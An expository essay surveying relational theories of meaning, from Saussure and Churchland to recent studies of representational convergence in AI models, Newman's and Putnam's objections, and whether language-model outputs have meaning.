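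This kind of mechanism is itself a pattern of connections, so its importance would not count against the relational view. McClelland also expects progress from research on individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Language models train on about 100,000 times as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime, and he suspects that people need so much less partly because of the way synapses change. If he is right, the details of a brain's parts affect how it acquires its connections, even if what it knows depends only on the resulting connections.

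## How similarity among representations can carry meaning

If a thought gets its meaning from how similar it is to the thinker's other thoughts, people with differently wired brains may still be able to share it. Their thoughts could have the same pattern of similarities even if none of their connection weights matched.

### Words as positions

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held a version of this idea. In lectures published in 1916, after his death, he argued that a word has its value only through its differences from the other words of its language. French speakers use "mouton" for both a sheep and its meat. The English word "sheep" has a different value because English also has "mutton" for the meat. Saussure thought that the sound of a word is arbitrary, so it could not supply the word's value.

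Saussure had no way to measure these differences. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth suggested that we know a word by its company, and in 2013 researchers at Google applied this idea in a program called Word2Vec. The program gives each word a vector of random numbers, then adjusts the numbers until a word's vector helps to predict the words that occur near it in a large body of text. "Dog" and "cat" both often occur near "vet" and "fur", so their vectors end up close together. Differences between vectors can carry meaning too. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". (The program usually has to ignore the three words in the question, because otherwise the closest word is often "king" itself.)

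*Computation and its Connotations*, a review on the blog deontologistics, presents Word2Vec as a vindication of Saussure, because the numbers in a word's vector matter only in comparison with those of other words. Three words are enough to show why. Put "dog", "cat" and "car" on a flat map, then turn the map a quarter-turn anticlockwise around the point (1.5, 2.5):

| Word | Before the turn | After the turn |
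|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| cat | (1, 0) | (4, 2) |
| car | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |

Every coordinate has changed, but the distances are all the same. "Dog" is still 1 from "cat" and 3 from "car", and "cat" is about 3.16 from "car", as before. If meaning depends on distances, the words mean the same thing in both maps. Real networks behave somewhat like this. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), networks that start training from different random weights end up with different coordinates, but the same clusters in nearly the same arrangement.

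Distance between word vectors is still a crude guide to meaning. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close even though the words are opposites. The review on deontologistics also points out that Saussure began with single signs, while only whole sentences can be true or false, and it favors Brandom's inferentialism, which starts from whole sentences.

### Can two minds share a concept?

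If a concept depends on everything else in a person's mind, even a difference as small as saying "damn" instead of "darn" could give two people different concepts. You and I could then never agree or disagree about dogs, because we would be talking about different things. I couldn't change my own mind about dogs either, since learning something new about them would give me a new concept.

Block suggested replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, but this helps only if we can say what makes two people's concepts similar. If your concept of a dog resembles mine because we both connect it with barking, we must already share the concept of barking.

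The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed an answer called state-space semantics. Each pattern of activation in a network can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each unit's activation, and Churchland identified the content of a state with its position in that space. For example, human colour vision depends on three processes, which compare red with green, blue with yellow, and light with dark, so a colour corresponds to a point in a space with three axes. On this view, two people have similar concepts if the corresponding points are close together.

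Fodor and Lepore objected that positions are comparable only within one space. If we compare coordinates directly between the original map and the turned one, the old "dog" at (0, 0) is closer to the new "car" at (1, 1) than to the new "dog" at (4, 1). We would conclude that one person's "dog" means roughly what the other's "car" means. Two brains also have different numbers of neurons, so their spaces don't have the same number of axes. Churchland could say that an axis in your space corresponds to one in mine if both represent brightness, but then he would be assuming the shared meaning he is trying to explain.

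Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered this objection by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained networks to sort colours into categories and varied how the colours were encoded, so that the same colour could be given to two networks as quite different patterns of numbers. To compare two networks, they presented the same colours to both and calculated, within each network, the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of colours. With 100 colours, this gives 4,950 distances per network. They then measured how strongly the two lists of distances correlated.

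This procedure does not require matching the axes. If the distances between three colours were 1, 3 and 3.16 in a network with two hidden units, and 2, 6 and 6.32 in a network with ten, the correlation between the two sets of distances would be perfect. Laakso and Cottrell found that the trained networks developed similar hidden representations despite their different inputs. In 2000 they reported that this also held for networks with different numbers of hidden units, and Churchland adopted their method as his reply to Fodor and Lepore.

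The reply answers the objection about axes. It also makes sense of Block's suggestion, because a correlation comes in degrees. But to make the measurement, the researchers must know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. They know this because they presented the same colour to both networks, so the matching depends on an external relation. The experiment therefore does not show that we can tell from internal relations alone which of your concepts corresponds to which of mine.

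Networks that do the same job also need not develop the same distances between their representations. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have different distances. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a main experiment, with 20 pairs of starting weights, in which networks recognised handwritten digits with matched accuracy but could still have different representations, depending on what they had learned earlier. These networks were tiny, and longer training might have removed the difference. Still, if similarity structure determines content, two people could respond to the world in nearly the same way and mean different things.

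### Is your red the same as mine?

Percy (2023), in *Your red isn't my red!*, uses a relational theory, "Connectionist Structuralism", to address whether two people share a concept of red. On this theory, each person's concept of redness is a part of their brain that works in the same way as some set of units and connections in a suitable network, and redness is not a universal that exists outside people's minds. He illustrates the theory with a network of 68 units and 118 connections that learns to link words and images for two colours and two kinds of object.

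Percy distinguishes four levels at which your red could be the same as mine. The most basic is agreeing about which things are red. Even this is hard to establish, because people disagree about where red becomes orange, and lighting and neighbouring colours affect how a colour looks. The second is having the same associations, including the word itself and the exact balance of love, anger, fire and danger that red brings to mind, which would probably require identical histories. The third is having the same pattern of connections in the same position within the whole brain, which is possible in principle but extremely unlikely. The fourth is sharing every property, which is impossible because the two concepts are in different places.

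Percy concludes that our reds are probably not identical but can be similar enough for practical purposes, such as choosing a carpet. This seems right for the concept of red, but as he acknowledges, whether red looks the same to both of us also depends on whether our brains produce experience in the same way.

His scheme has no clear place for the kind of sameness that Laakso and Cottrell measured. Two of their networks could have different numbers of units, and so fail to match at the third level, but still represent colours at the same relative distances from one another. This sameness requires more than agreement about which things are red but less than identical wiring, so it is a good candidate for what people share when they share a concept.

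### Counting shared neighbours

Neuroscientists later adopted a method similar to Laakso and Cottrell's. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare brain activity with computer models without having to decide which unit in a model corresponds to which part of a brain. Researchers record how a brain responds to a set of pictures and make a table of how different the responses are for each pair of pictures. They make another table for the model's responses to the same pictures and compare the two tables.

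There are now so many rival measures that an essay in The Transmitter, *Mind over metrics*, describes the field as hopelessly full of them. The most common in machine learning is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the whole table of similarities in one system with the whole table in the other. A simpler measure, mutual nearest neighbours, only considers which items are closest to one another:

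*score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k*

Here *n* is the number of items, *A(i)* is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in system A, and *B(i)* is the corresponding set in system B. The bars count the items that the two sets share, and Σ adds up these counts over all items. A score of 1 means that every item has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both systems.

Suppose we add "van" to the original map at (0, 4), close to "car", and set *k* to 1. "Dog" and "cat" are then each other's nearest neighbours, as are "car" and "van". Suppose a second system has the same nearest neighbours, except that "van" is closest to "dog". Three of the four words have the same neighbour in both systems, so the score is 0.75. If the second system instead has all the same neighbours but places the vehicles 100 times farther from the animals, the score is 1, although many of the distances are very different.

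Two systems can have a high similarity score even when they respond to different features. If every picture of a boat in an experiment also shows water, a network that detects only water may group the pictures just as a person who recognises boats would. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar representations could explain why comparisons between artificial networks and primate vision have produced contradictory results.

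### Do all good models converge?

Most early research on similarity between AI models was limited to computer vision, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared image models with text models and proposed that as AI models improve, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and the models are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

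Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by which photographs of places each model represented as most similar. Models that did well on a wide range of other visual tasks resembled each other closely, while weaker ones varied more. The team then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as most similar belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented as most similar.

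They offered three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also described an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Some models learn to make the similarity between two things match a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

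*PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]*

If dogs appear in one scene in 100 and leads in one in 200, they would appear together by chance in one scene in 20,000. If they appear together in one scene in 1,000, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures of dogs and leads occur together as often as sentences about them, so a model of this kind would learn the same similarities from either.

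Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and that no picture can express a belief in freedom of speech. They found that longer, more detailed captions produced better agreement, as their explanation predicts. They also found that models of text arranged colours roughly as people do, as did a calculation based on how often colours appear near each other in photographs.

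The highest alignment score between vision and language models was 0.16, which means that the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment. For about 1,000 items and ten neighbours, a random match would give a score of about 0.01. So the models overlap much more than chance would predict, but they are far from sharing a single representation.

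### Translation without a dictionary

Huh and colleagues still needed to know which caption belonged to which picture. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to match two models without any such pairs. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage of text, and different models usually give the same passage completely different vectors. The team trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other.

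The translator is a set of networks that convert each model's vectors into a common space and out again. It is trained without examples of correct translations, so it has to match the two models' spaces by their shape, much as one could align two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. The training uses three indirect tests. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from the second model's real ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. Passages that were similar before translation should also be similar afterwards.

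Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the second model was the vector for the same passage. When the two models came from different families, it was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time, while comparing the vectors without translation almost never worked. For models from the same family, comparing without translation worked nearly perfectly, so the translator's success with those models means much less. Using another program that turns vectors back into text, the team recovered some information from up to 80% of a small sample of emails, although the reconstructions were imperfect.

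This largely answers the worry about Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, because for these models the relations among vectors are specific enough to match vectors in one model to those in the other without matched examples. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which include rotations, like turning a map.

The method has important limits. On medical records, the accuracy for models from different families fell to between 1% and 60%, which is still far above chance but too low for a universal code. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from 72% to complete failure. Training was unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result. In one test, removing any of several parts of the method reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero. The translator did not need the same passages on both sides, but both sets of training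 passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, which makes the two shapes easier to match.

### Neighbours without distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way similarity was measured. Larger models have longer vectors, and for a fixed number of items, longer vectors raise the CKA score that two unrelated systems get by chance. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A chance match becomes more likely as the number of comparisons grows, from 144 for two 12-layer models to 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

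To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that scores from shuffled captions would exceed only about 5% of the time. They changed any score below the threshold to zero and rescaled higher scores by dividing the amount above the threshold by the largest amount possible. For example, with a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

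Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. Before the correction, CKA scores rose steadily as the language models improved, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the scores with model size. For scores based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Even among nearby items, the models matched on which ones were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models are converging on shared neighbourhoods.

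*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement by how much each hypothesis requires two systems to have in common. Two systems that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but systems can agree on neighbours and very little else. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement on distances. Its main evidence still holds after the correction, but it concerns only neighbours and so does not support that claim.

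The difference matters for Churchland's theory. If content depends on all the distances in a space, a vision model and a language model share little content. If it depends only on neighbours, they share more, but the content is less detailed. Both models could put "dog" next to "cat" and "car" next to "van" but differ in how far apart they place animals and vehicles. Laakso and Cottrell succeeded using all the distances, but their networks all learned the same task from the same colours, so the result may not extend to minds that learn from different senses.

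### Could shared training data explain it?

Models might be similar because they have all learned about one world or from the same websites. These explanations are hard to separate. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that no one can make today's large models completely independent, because their training data overlap so much, and treats the question as open.

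Comparing vision models with language models helps, since pictures and sentences have no data directly in common. But people choose what to photograph and write about, and often put the pictures and sentences on the same web pages, so what the models share may reflect what people select from reality. For example, if most dogs shown and described online were on leads, both kinds of model could learn to associate dogs with leads, even if most dogs in the world ran free.

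Similar designs could also make models alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, while trained ones averaged 0.612. Training therefore made the models less similar. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and the shared statistics of language rather than to a common model of reality.

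That conclusion goes too far, because untrained models may be similar in a different way from trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks shared some structure when they received the same images, but that this structure was very unlike the one shared by 162 trained models. It also predicted activity less accurately in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects, with an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for the structure shared by trained models. Network design and image statistics therefore explain some of the similarity among vision models, and learning explains some of the rest.

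A better test would be to train models on artificial worlds that differ in known ways and check whether the models' representations differ accordingly. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even a perfect match between models would show that they organise information in the same way, but not what the information is about.

### The same shape in different places

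All of these studies compare one system with another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for matching patterns inside a single language model. It examines whether a model arranges words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", in the same way as the corresponding temperatures, such as 1 °C and 100 °C.

They found a vector for each of 18 water words and 131 temperatures by averaging the model's activations on texts that express the concept and subtracting the average for texts that do not. They call the difference between two vectors in the same group a move. The move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured the angle between every pair of moves within each group and checked whether pairs with similar directions in one group corresponded to pairs with similar directions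 in the other.

In a small model called Gemma, the rankings had a correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the words to different temperatures gave 0.31 on average, which is well above zero because two moves that start or end at the same word are bound to be somewhat alike. The two groups therefore have roughly similar shapes, but the corresponding moves were nearly at right angles, so the model does not have a single direction for "warmer" that both groups use.

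The researchers also tested three common metaphors. They collected the vectors for "attack", "defend" and "retreat" from texts about literal warfare, and found that the model arranged them much like the vectors for "criticise", "justify" and "back down". Words for size matched words for importance, and words for food matched words for ideas, although at one layer the food result was no longer significant once they removed a single pair of words. Two much larger models gave similar results. When the researchers compared professions, matching, for example, doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, only two of the ten pairs of professions agreed more than chance would predict.

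Cowley and colleagues think that models arrange related subjects in similar ways because this makes them easy to compare. The results for temperature and size may have a simpler explanation, since both comparisons involve ordered scales, and any two ordered scales may have somewhat similar shapes in a model. Random reassignment destroys the order, so it cannot rule this out. Comparing unrelated scales, such as size and temperature, would help test it. This explanation does not fit the result for arguments and warfare, which makes that result more interesting.

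If they are right, a concept's position depends partly on its relations to very distant concepts, much as Hayek thought a complete description of one colour would have to mention tones and smells. They may also explain why Gröger and colleagues found so little agreement on overall distances. Two models are likely to arrange related subjects in the same way, but they can put unrelated ones anywhere. If so, models should agree about distant concepts when those concepts are related, which researchers could test directly. It is also unclear whether a model uses these matching shapes when it reasons. To find out, researchers would have to change one group's shape and check whether the model's comparisons get worse.

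## Whether a pattern of relations fits only one set of meanings

The translator vec2vec could match two models' vectors because their arrangement was distinctive enough to rule out most other matchings. It would be a further step to conclude that a detailed enough pattern of relations also determines what its parts are about. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a serious problem with a similar idea in Bertrand Russell's theory of what we can know about the physical world.

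### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that we know what our own perceptions are like but can infer only the structure of whatever causes them. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that the sounds reaching our ears differ in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared this knowledge of structure to what one could tell a blind person about a picture.

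Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example was a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though the dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance.

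Newman argued that if we know only the structure of the physical world, we know that some relation arranges things in a certain pattern, but not which relation it is. Russell, however, had defined "relation" so broadly that any list of pairs counts as one. Suppose someone says that some relation arranges a spoon, a shoe, a candle and a cup in a ring. We can make this true by listing four pairs: spoon and shoe, shoe and candle, candle and cup, cup and spoon. The relation is "being paired on this list". Another list would arrange the same objects in a row. The statement about the ring is therefore true of any four things, so we learn from it only that there are four of them.

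Russell's theory implies that we could discover almost nothing about the physical world except how many things it contains. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, stress that this fits badly with science. Whether matter consists of atoms is a question about structure, but physicists needed evidence to answer it.

Russell wrote to Newman that his own claims were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed of not having noticed. He said he had been assuming that we perceive one relation directly, the overlap of events in space and time, and that this relation also holds among events nobody perceives. Newman had suggested a similar repair in his article. The repair works, but if we can know one thing about the physical world besides its structure, it is hard to say why we couldn't know others.

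Russell could instead have replied that a list of pairs isn't a real relation in the way that knowing someone is. Newman answered that real relations are almost as easy to find. If four things are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the first thing to each of the others but doesn't connect the others to one another, so it arranges them in a star. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list. To exclude it, Russell would have had to say that the relation among physical events is important. Newman thought we could have no grounds for saying this if all we knew about the relation was which things it connects.

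Rudolf Carnap had run into the same difficulty in his own project. He proposed to count only "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that people can experience, and to treat foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject the proposal because we cannot determine which relations are natural by logic alone.

A relational theory of mind can do this without logic by naming its relations. Lewis's method removes the words "pain" and "anxiety" from the toy theory but keeps "causes", and most pairs of states do not fit what remains. If we also replaced "causes" with "has some relation to", any two states would fit. Newman's objection refutes a theory that specifies only a mind's structure, but it is much weaker against one that specifies causal relations, which experimenters can test by changing one state and watching another.

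### Cats, cherries and the Eiffel Tower

About fifty years later, Putnam (1980) used a similar argument against a common view of how words refer to things. In *Models and Reality*, he argued that more than one interpretation of our words would fit everything we say and observe. His main example was the standard theory of sets, which implies that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Yet if the theory is consistent, it has an interpretation that contains no more objects than there are whole numbers.

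*The model theoretic argument*, on PhilPapers, summarises a simpler version of the argument, which reshuffles what words refer to. Suppose Tom is a sleeping cat, and we reinterpret English by swapping Tom and the Eiffel Tower. "Tom" now refers to the tower. "Cat" applies to the tower and to every cat except Tom, and "asleep" applies to the tower and to everything asleep except Tom. "Tom is a cat" and "Tom is asleep" are still true. So is "the Eiffel Tower is made of iron", which is now about Tom. If we reinterpret words for relations in the same way, every true sentence stays true, including every report of an observation.

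Putnam took the absurd result that "cat" might really refer to cherries as a reason to reject metaphysical realism, the view that the world makes our theories true or false regardless of whether we could ever find out. He preferred to say that we understand a sentence by knowing what would verify it.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument but thought it refuted a different view, that all words could get their references the way "X", "Y" and "Z" do in his detective's story. The story can give those three names references because its other words already have theirs. If no word has a reference yet, almost any world provides some way to make the whole theory true, so something besides the theory must limit what words refer to.

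One suggestion is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with the other words. Lewis replied that causation itself, not the truth of a sentence about causation, limits reference. This seems right, because cats can cause us to use the word "cat" whether or not anyone has an unambiguous word for causation.

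Lewis preferred a different limit. He thought some things and classes are more natural than others, and that words refer to natural ones where possible. The silver things are a fairly natural class. The object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in his sentence is a poor candidate, although he did refer to it by describing it. Favoring natural referents rules out the class that contains the Eiffel Tower and all cats but Tom. It does not help when two equally natural things fit the same position, as H2O and XYZ do in Putnam's Twin Earth example. To choose between them, we need to know which liquid the speaker has dealt with.

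### Rings and triangles

Newman and Putnam were free to choose relations in the world that suited the pattern. If we instead fix the relations in both the pattern and the world, the number of ways to match the two depends on how symmetrical the pattern is.

Imagine a system with four internal states in a ring, each similar to its two neighbours but not to the state opposite. We want to match them with the seasons, each of which is similar to the one before and the one after. Spring can go in any of the four positions. Summer must go next to it, which leaves two choices. Autumn must then be opposite spring, and winter takes the last place. So 4 × 2 = 8 labellings preserve every relation. Extra information reduces the number:

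| What the labelling must respect | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Which states are similar | 8 |
| Which states are similar, and which one is summer | 2 |
| Which state follows which | 4 |
| Which state follows which, and which one is summer | 1 |

When a pattern is uneven, only one labelling fits, even without such help. In the earlier example, "dog" and "cat" were 1 apart, "dog" and "car" were 3 apart, and "cat" and "car" were about 3.16 apart. If the labels are removed, the two closest points must be "dog" and "cat", the remaining point must be "car", and "dog" must be the closer of the two to "car". The patterns in real minds and large networks are presumably much more like this triangle than like the ring, so defenders of the relational view have a good answer to objections that rely on symmetry alone.

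But suppose three villages happen to be 1, 3 and 3.16 kilometres apart. The words can be matched with the villages in exactly one way, yet they are still not about the villages. Matching also works equally well in both directions, whereas a street map is about a city and not the reverse.

A defender could object that this is a coincidence, and that such coincidences are hard to believe in larger systems. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 items with 20 others. If one of them preserves all the distances, the two systems probably have a common source, or one has influenced the other. The match is good evidence of where the systems came from, but it doesn't make either of them about the other. Two prints of a photograph match in every detail, but neither is a picture of the other. Similarly, translation between language models can show which vectors correspond, but not whether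 a matched pair is about dogs or only about the word "dog".

### What a state is for

Many philosophers think that what is missing is function, which is also the usual answer to the puzzle about the frog and the bee. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since hearts exist today because they pumped blood in our ancestors. According to teleosemantics, a theory associated especially with Ruth Millikan, internal states get their content from functions of this kind. For example, evolution favoured some cells in the visual cortex because they carry information about edges, so if an optical illusion activates them when there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

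Function can also narrow down what a state is about. When someone sees a dog, their brain state carries information about the dog, but also about the light it reflects and the image in the eye. Landau and Keren argue that to choose among these, we have to know how the rest of the system uses the state. They think comparisons between AI models leave out this use, and so cannot distinguish a correct representation from an error. For example, two vision models that both mistake a horse for a dog in poor light may represent the picture in the same way, and this would raise their similarity score even though both are wrong.

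Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, shows how function and structure could work together. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place. Cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to plan short routes. If the connections matched the surroundings badly, the rat would choose bad routes, so the match helps explain why it finds good ones.

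On this account, which draws on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a match has to meet two conditions. First, the system must respond to the internal relations that match. If brain cells differed slightly in colour, the relations among their shades might match relations in the environment, but no process in the brain would respond to the shades. Second, the match must help the system succeed. The distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this match doesn't help the frog.

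Theories that rely on history have trouble with a case Donald Davidson imagined, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" has all the internal relations of an ordinary person but no past, so classic teleosemantics implies that its thoughts are about nothing. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but holds that they acquire it once Swampman starts to learn from success and failure. Many people will still find it hard to believe that Swampman could at first talk about the weather without thinking about it. Copies of a trained network are less of a problem. Engineers copy a network because the original works, so the copy's states may inherit their functions, much as a newborn's heart does. Only a network whose weights came out right by chance would be like Swampman.

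### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment raises the same problem for systems that learn only from text. Two castaways on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable, and the octopus listens in. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place, relying only on which signals tend to follow which. Bender and Koller concluded that its messages mean nothing to it.

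Bender and Koller (2020) expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore assume that the castaways might never notice, and ask whether the messages would have any meaning besides the one the castaways read into them.

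In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked a similar question about programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up one word after another, but each definition contains only more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model seems to be in the same position with its vectors.

They point out that people use "grounding" to mean connecting a word with other words, with images and movements, with facts in a database, or with what another speaker means by it. In their view none of these solves the problem, because each connects representations with other representations. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch helps only if the image is already about pitches. Words need a connection with the things themselves, except perhaps for words like "and". Piantadosi and Hill would reject this starting point, since they regard reference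 as optional, but it is hard to see how a word for coconuts could work without reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can nevertheless meet the two conditions of teleosemantics: their states can carry information about the world, and training can select those states for carrying it. Text carries such information because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Williams doubts that the link between text and world is this simple, because people so often write about things that are absent, fictional or merely possible, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

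The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a model first learns to predict text, which seems to select internal states only for tracking words. But developers then train chatbots further on people's preferences. If judges always prefer the answer with fewer falsehoods, and training makes such answers more likely, then internal states that help produce true answers will survive because they do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that tracking the facts is part of those states' function.

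This is a strong argument, but judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all made the same mistake about uranium, training would favour the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that teachers pass on mistakes too, and their pupils' thoughts are still about uranium. Even so, it is unclear whether the function of the model's states is to track the facts or what judges will accept.

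In a later blog post of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the board, and these states affect which moves the networks predict. But a board game is a favourable case, because the positions of the pieces determine which moves are legal, while texts about dogs depend much more loosely on dogs.

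They also deny that adding a camera or a robot body would solve the problem. A model that receives images might still represent only patterns of pixels. Some newer robots are better candidates for representing more than pixels, because their training combines images, language and movement, and favours internal states that help their actions succeed.

One reader objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them. Another reader observed that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide them successfully. The theory may therefore imply that these controllers also represent something, which some people will see as a reason to reject the theory.

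### If Poland moved its capital

Williams applies his two conditions to language models using an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that some models, when answering a question about the capital of Poland, add a particular vector partway through their processing, which changes their answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in a case where the model would have answered "China", its answer shifted towards "Beijing". Often the vector only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment still suggests that models respond to relations among their own vectors, whereas a brain whose cells happened to differ in colour would not respond to those differences.

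This does not show whether those relations match the relation between countries and their capitals or just a pattern in how people use the names. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" gives a false answer but predicts well what people write. Whether it has succeeded depends on its task. Williams thinks that a model trained only on text has the task of predicting text, and that training on human preferences can add the task of answering truthfully.

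But a model could also use the facts as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the right capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Williams therefore proposes an experiment that uses cases where the facts and the text diverge. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could push a model's internal arrangement towards the true pairs or towards the frequent ones, and see which change improves its performance more.

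Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 by changing two models' activations for city names so that they corresponded less well to the cities' real coordinates. The models became significantly worse at identifying which country each city was in. Making the activations correspond better helped only slightly. As Williams notes, the researchers did not compare these changes with changes to word patterns. They also scored answers for truth, although these models had learned only to predict text. The result makes it more plausible that language models use a map of the world, but word patterns could still explain it.

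### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that meaning requires something else, namely intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window". The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would judge that what she said is false. If they are right, her intention helps determine what "bat" means, even when all her listeners interpret it differently.

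Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many languages, so something about speakers must connect their words to the conventions of one of them. They argue that language models lack the intentions needed to make this connection because they learn only to predict pieces of text. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors shows which of these they stand for. When a model produces a sentence about bats, we supply the meaning ourselves, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form words. We can still learn from the sentence because it is often true on the interpretation that makes it relevant to our question.

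They also reject the idea that a model could mean "and" just by following the right rules. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, but the 1s and 0s could stand for bright and dim lights as easily as for true and false. If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the same gate outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true, so it computes "or". We can tell which of the two it computes only if we know what its states stand for or how some larger system uses them.

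Other philosophers argue that a speaker needs to do little to inherit a word's meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that she can refer to him because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him, and that models can too because the text they learn from has the same history of meaningful use.

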